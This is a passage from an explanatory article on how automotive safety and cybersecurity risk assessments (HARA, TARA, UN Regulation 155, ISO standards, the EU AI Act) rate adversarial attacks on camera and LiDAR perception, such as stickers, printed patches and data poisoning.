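- Severity, from S1 to S3, is how badly it could injure people.
- Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
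- Controllability, from C1 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to prevent the harm.

The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard's table is equivalent to adding the S, E and C numbers. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while a lower sum requires no ASIL. For a driverless car in a town, a fatal collision (S3), a common situation (E4) and nobody who can take over (C3) add up to 10, or ASIL D. With an attentive driver who can usually brake in time (C2), the sum falls to 9, or ASIL C.

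Feasibility and exposure look alike, since both lower the priority of some harmful events. But an analyst cannot put one in place of the other. If faults occur at random at a rate *λ* and the car spends a share *e* of its time in the dangerous situation, harmful events occur at a rate of about

*λe*

If attackers make *n* attempts and a share *s* succeeds, the number of harmful events is *ns*. This leaves out the exposure share *e* because attackers choose the moment and the place. Pedestrians are rare on motorways at night, so HARA may rate the exposure as E1 and reduce the ASIL from D to A. That reduction is not justified for an attacker who can wait for that situation or create it.

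Feasibility ratings also don't measure *n*, because they leave out motive. In ISO 26262, E4 typically means a situation that makes up more than 10 per cent of driving time, so an analyst who translated high feasibility into E4 would be claiming that attacks are that common.

Attacks can also affect many cars at once. A published adversarial patch may work on a whole model range from the day it is published, whereas a random fault such as a worn connector occurs in one car at a time. HARA and TARA can share descriptions of the function and the harm, but they need separate ratings for how the harm comes about.

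### A joint workflow and the "medium" sticker

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines safety and security analyses in one workflow. Both start from the same item definition and identify hazards and threats side by side. The safety analysis ends with safety goals, and the security analysis ends with risk treatment. The paper applies the workflow to camera perception in cars that drive themselves at least part of the time, covering five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor generalisation to new scenes and a lack of robustness to small changes.

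The table shows some of their feasibility ratings and the reasons they give.

| Threat | Feasibility | Reason | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted object in the scene | Medium | Physical access | High |
| Sticker that makes a vehicle register as empty road | Medium | Physical proximity | High |
| Object unlike the training data | Medium | Rare input | High |
| Object that makes no sense in the scene | Low | Detectable if monitored | Medium |
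| Manipulated images in the training data | High | Easy injection | High |

Physical access alone does not justify a medium rating. In Annex G's point system, even a difficult window of opportunity adds 10 points, and a medium rating starts at 14. The attack-vector method would give a medium rating only if the analyst classed the sticker as an adjacent attack.

The attacker does not need access to the target car either, and can put the sticker on their own vehicle at any time. As with the printed bag, feasibility is therefore high if a pattern from a public model works and very low if the attacker needs the car's own network, so a medium rating fits neither case. For a severe impact, the risk value would be 5 in the first case and 2 in the second, and a company might well accept a risk of 2.

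"Rare input" is an argument about exposure, or how often strange objects appear in ordinary traffic. They are rare there, but an attacker can bring one. "Detectable if monitored" depends on a defence the manufacturer may not have built, so it should count in the rating only after somebody has tested the monitoring. "Easy injection" seems to overstate what an attacker can do unless the manufacturer collects training images from sources outsiders can reach.

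Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the levels by their own judgement, and that incident data or the judgement of several experts might change them. Their treatment for the sticker, training and testing the network against physical attacks, makes sense whether the attack's feasibility is medium or high. The rating matters most if the true level is very low, because the money might then be better spent elsewhere.

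### Regulations and safety standards

To sell a vehicle model in the EU and many other markets, a manufacturer needs official permission, called type approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of that approval. The manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle with proportionate measures and test those measures before approval. The assessment must cover the threats listed in Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk".

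Two entries in Annex 5 come close to covering attacks on perception: interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. No entry mentions patches or adversarial examples. For sensor interference, the annex prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, which would do nothing against a radar jammer. In such cases the regulation requires the manufacturer to find another suitable measure.

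The authority also tests a sample of the documented defences. Under UNECE's text, this sampling focuses mainly, but not only, on risks that the assessment rates as high. An official test is therefore less likely to expose a rating that is wrongly low.

The safety standards differ in how far they go:

- ISO 21448 deals with harm from functions that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Shimizu and colleagues note that its first version, ISO/PAS 21448, left security out of scope.
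- ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks. It addresses poor robustness directly and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data.
- UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, explicitly names adversarial vulnerability, according to the same review, and calls for a rigorous justification of every safety claim.

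None of these requires a particular feasibility level. A manufacturer could use ISO 21448 to study why a camera misses people when the sun is low, and the same weakness may help someone design an adversarial patch. Only the security analysis covers who would design one and how much effort it would take.

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit about deliberate attacks. Its Article 15 lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the threats that high-risk systems must withstand. The Act applies to cars indirectly, because the duty falls first on those who write the vehicle rules. According to the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), future type-approval rules must take the Act's requirements into account where AI is a safety component, with full application scheduled for 2 August 2027.

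Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined the 2021 draft of the Act and found the term "safety component" hard to apply to cars. In machinery law, it means a part that the product could run without, such as an emergency stop. Nearly everything that keeps an autonomous car safe is also necessary for it to drive. Pedestrian detection for AEB should qualify under the draft's definition because its failure endangers people, but Fernández Llorca and colleagues want lawmakers to state which AI systems count as safety components.

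### A trial audit

Auditors need a way to check whether a system meets robustness rules. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues at BSI, the parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT, proposes 50 requirements for auditing AI in vehicles. It links each requirement to the ASIL levels, so an auditor can select the requirements that suit the function.

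They also rated how applicable attacks are to ten vehicle functions, considering whether an attack scales, whether anyone has demonstrated it and what access it requires.

| Function | How easily attacks apply | Safety relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign display | Simple | Low |
| Lane keeping | Simple | High |
| Collision avoidance, including AEB | Medium | High |
| Detection of road users | Medium | High |
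| Adaptive cruise control | Complex | High |
| Driver monitoring | Unrealistic | Medium |

These levels are relative to the other functions, so "medium" for AEB does not correspond to 14 to 19 points in Annex G. The team used them to choose an example for a trial audit, not to decide which requirements apply. The requirement it tested, that performance must stay within an allowed worst-case error, is highly recommended at all four ASILs, regardless of how hard an attack is.

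For the trial, the auditors trained a network to classify German traffic signs and set 90 per cent accuracy as the minimum. The network fell short both in simulated heavy rain, at about 79 per cent, and under a digital attack, at about 21 per cent.

Alagarswamy and colleagues point out that physical attacks are a bigger threat and deserve more testing. Their digital attack could also change each colour value by 0.3. If the values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is a very strong disturbance, and the 21 per cent figure is a poor estimate of a sticker's effect. The rain result is more worrying because no attacker was involved.

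The 10 per cent error limit was only an example, and AEB would need a different one. If that much error meant missing one pedestrian in ten, no authority should approve the car. An audit of AEB would also have to measure whether the car stops, as well as whether the network detects the pedestrian. BSI describes the project's results as a first step towards a technical guideline.

### The EU risk assessment

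In January 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group, in which EU member states coordinate on cybersecurity, published its assessment of connected and automated vehicles. National experts had identified 107 risks and rated the impact and likelihood of each. The 14 top risks were rated critical in impact and medium in likelihood, the highest combination any risk received. One is that an attacker uses adversarial techniques to change how an automated driving system behaves.

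The experts cite stickers on road signs, projected phantoms and the LiDAR attack on a car at 60 km/h. They also write that nobody has recorded an attack on a vehicle's onboard AI, and that such an attack would be hard to prove. Their medium likelihood rating is therefore a judgement about plausibility and motive, and an analyst should not copy it into a TARA as a medium feasibility rating.

The assessment treats sensors as a separate group and scores most of their risks lower. The NIS Cooperation Group explains that attacks such as LiDAR spoofing do harm by causing errors in the software that processes the data, so it covers them under that software. This is reasonable for the EU as a whole but risky for a company, because the sensor supplier may leave spoofing to the software team while the software team assumes the sensor's data is genuine. In the case of the missed pedestrian, one team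 should be responsible for the whole path from the patch or jammer to the brakes.

The group considers existing measures for sensors adequate if the sensors are sufficiently isolated from critical systems. It bases this partly on UN Regulation 155's threat list, which it says explicitly includes manipulation and spoofing of sensor inputs. The list is less explicit than that, and a manufacturer that covered only its examples would have no defence against an adversarial patch.

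### When a rating has to change

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessment current and to monitor new threats. At least once a year, they must report the results of this monitoring, including new attacks, and confirm that their defences still work. They must also notify the approval authority of any change to the vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity.

Three kinds of event matter most for perception. The table lists them and shows how each can affect the missed-pedestrian case.

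| Event | Possible effect | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes an attack | A patch that took six months now takes a few weeks | Run the published method on the car |
| The manufacturer changes a sensor | A new camera lacks an infrared filter, or a new LiDAR uses pulse coding | Repeat the tests that depend on that sensor |
| The manufacturer updates the network | An old patch stops working, or one that used to fail starts to work | Repeat a fixed set of patch tests before release |

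A new product can have the same effect as a published attack. If a company sold a tracking rig that a proficient user could master in a week, the score for flooding the LiDAR of a car moving at 60 km/h would drop from 27 points to 18, and the risk value for a missed pedestrian would rise from 2 to 4.

Network updates are harder to manage because they can change security unintentionally. Engineers may retrain a network to detect people better in rain and also make it easier to fool with a certain pattern. They have to notify the authority if the update affects cybersecurity, which they can find out only by testing. A quick first check would be to run each updated network on the same set of photographs of printed patches, taken under many conditions. This would miss patterns that work only on the new network, so the testers should also compute some new patterns for it.

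The duty to monitor lasts until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. In May 2026, Germany asked the responsible UN working party for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Germany also asked what happens if the manufacturer goes out of business, which may well occur while LiDARs it rated are still in use.

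### Leaving out low-feasibility attacks

Manufacturers have a practical reason to leave low-feasibility attacks out of a safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough. Breier and Hou accept that testing every control unit against every physical attack would cost too much, and 102 sensor scenarios for a single braking function raise the same problem. UN Regulation 155 also requires proportionate measures rather than a defence against every attack.

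The opposite approach is to ignore feasibility. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) adapts the automotive procedure to energy storage and assesses all threats by impact alone. It calls this the conservative choice, because a feasibility rating would need data from each site, but also lists it as a limitation. If a bag with a printed pattern and a roadside laser could each make a vehicle miss a pedestrian, this approach would give them the same priority, so analysts would consider both but have no reason to start with the bag.

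The disagreement is largely about how much to trust a low rating. As Breier and Hou argue, rating an attack step very low amounts to claiming that the implementation strongly resists it, even if nobody has checked. The network's secrecy is an unchecked reason for excluding the patch attack, while an infrared filter on the camera is a sound reason for excluding an infrared attack.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company that retains a risk on the basis of assumptions records its reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which it can then monitor. For the LiDAR attack, the claim might state that no ready-made tracking rig is on sale, and the company would check every year whether this was still true. It would add no countermeasure for now, but would reconsider that decision if such a rig went on sale.

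An amendment to UN Regulation 155 proposed in May 2026 applies similar logic to equipment that manufacturers add to approved vehicles. It would exempt devices with negligible cyber risk from further assessment if they connect only through an approved interface. The manufacturer would still have to list them in the approval documents.

Some defences make the choice less important. Slowing down whenever the car's camera and radar disagree about an object ahead helps against the printed bag, the jammer and attacks that nobody has rated yet. It does not help against an object hidden from both sensors, so that attack still needs its own rating.
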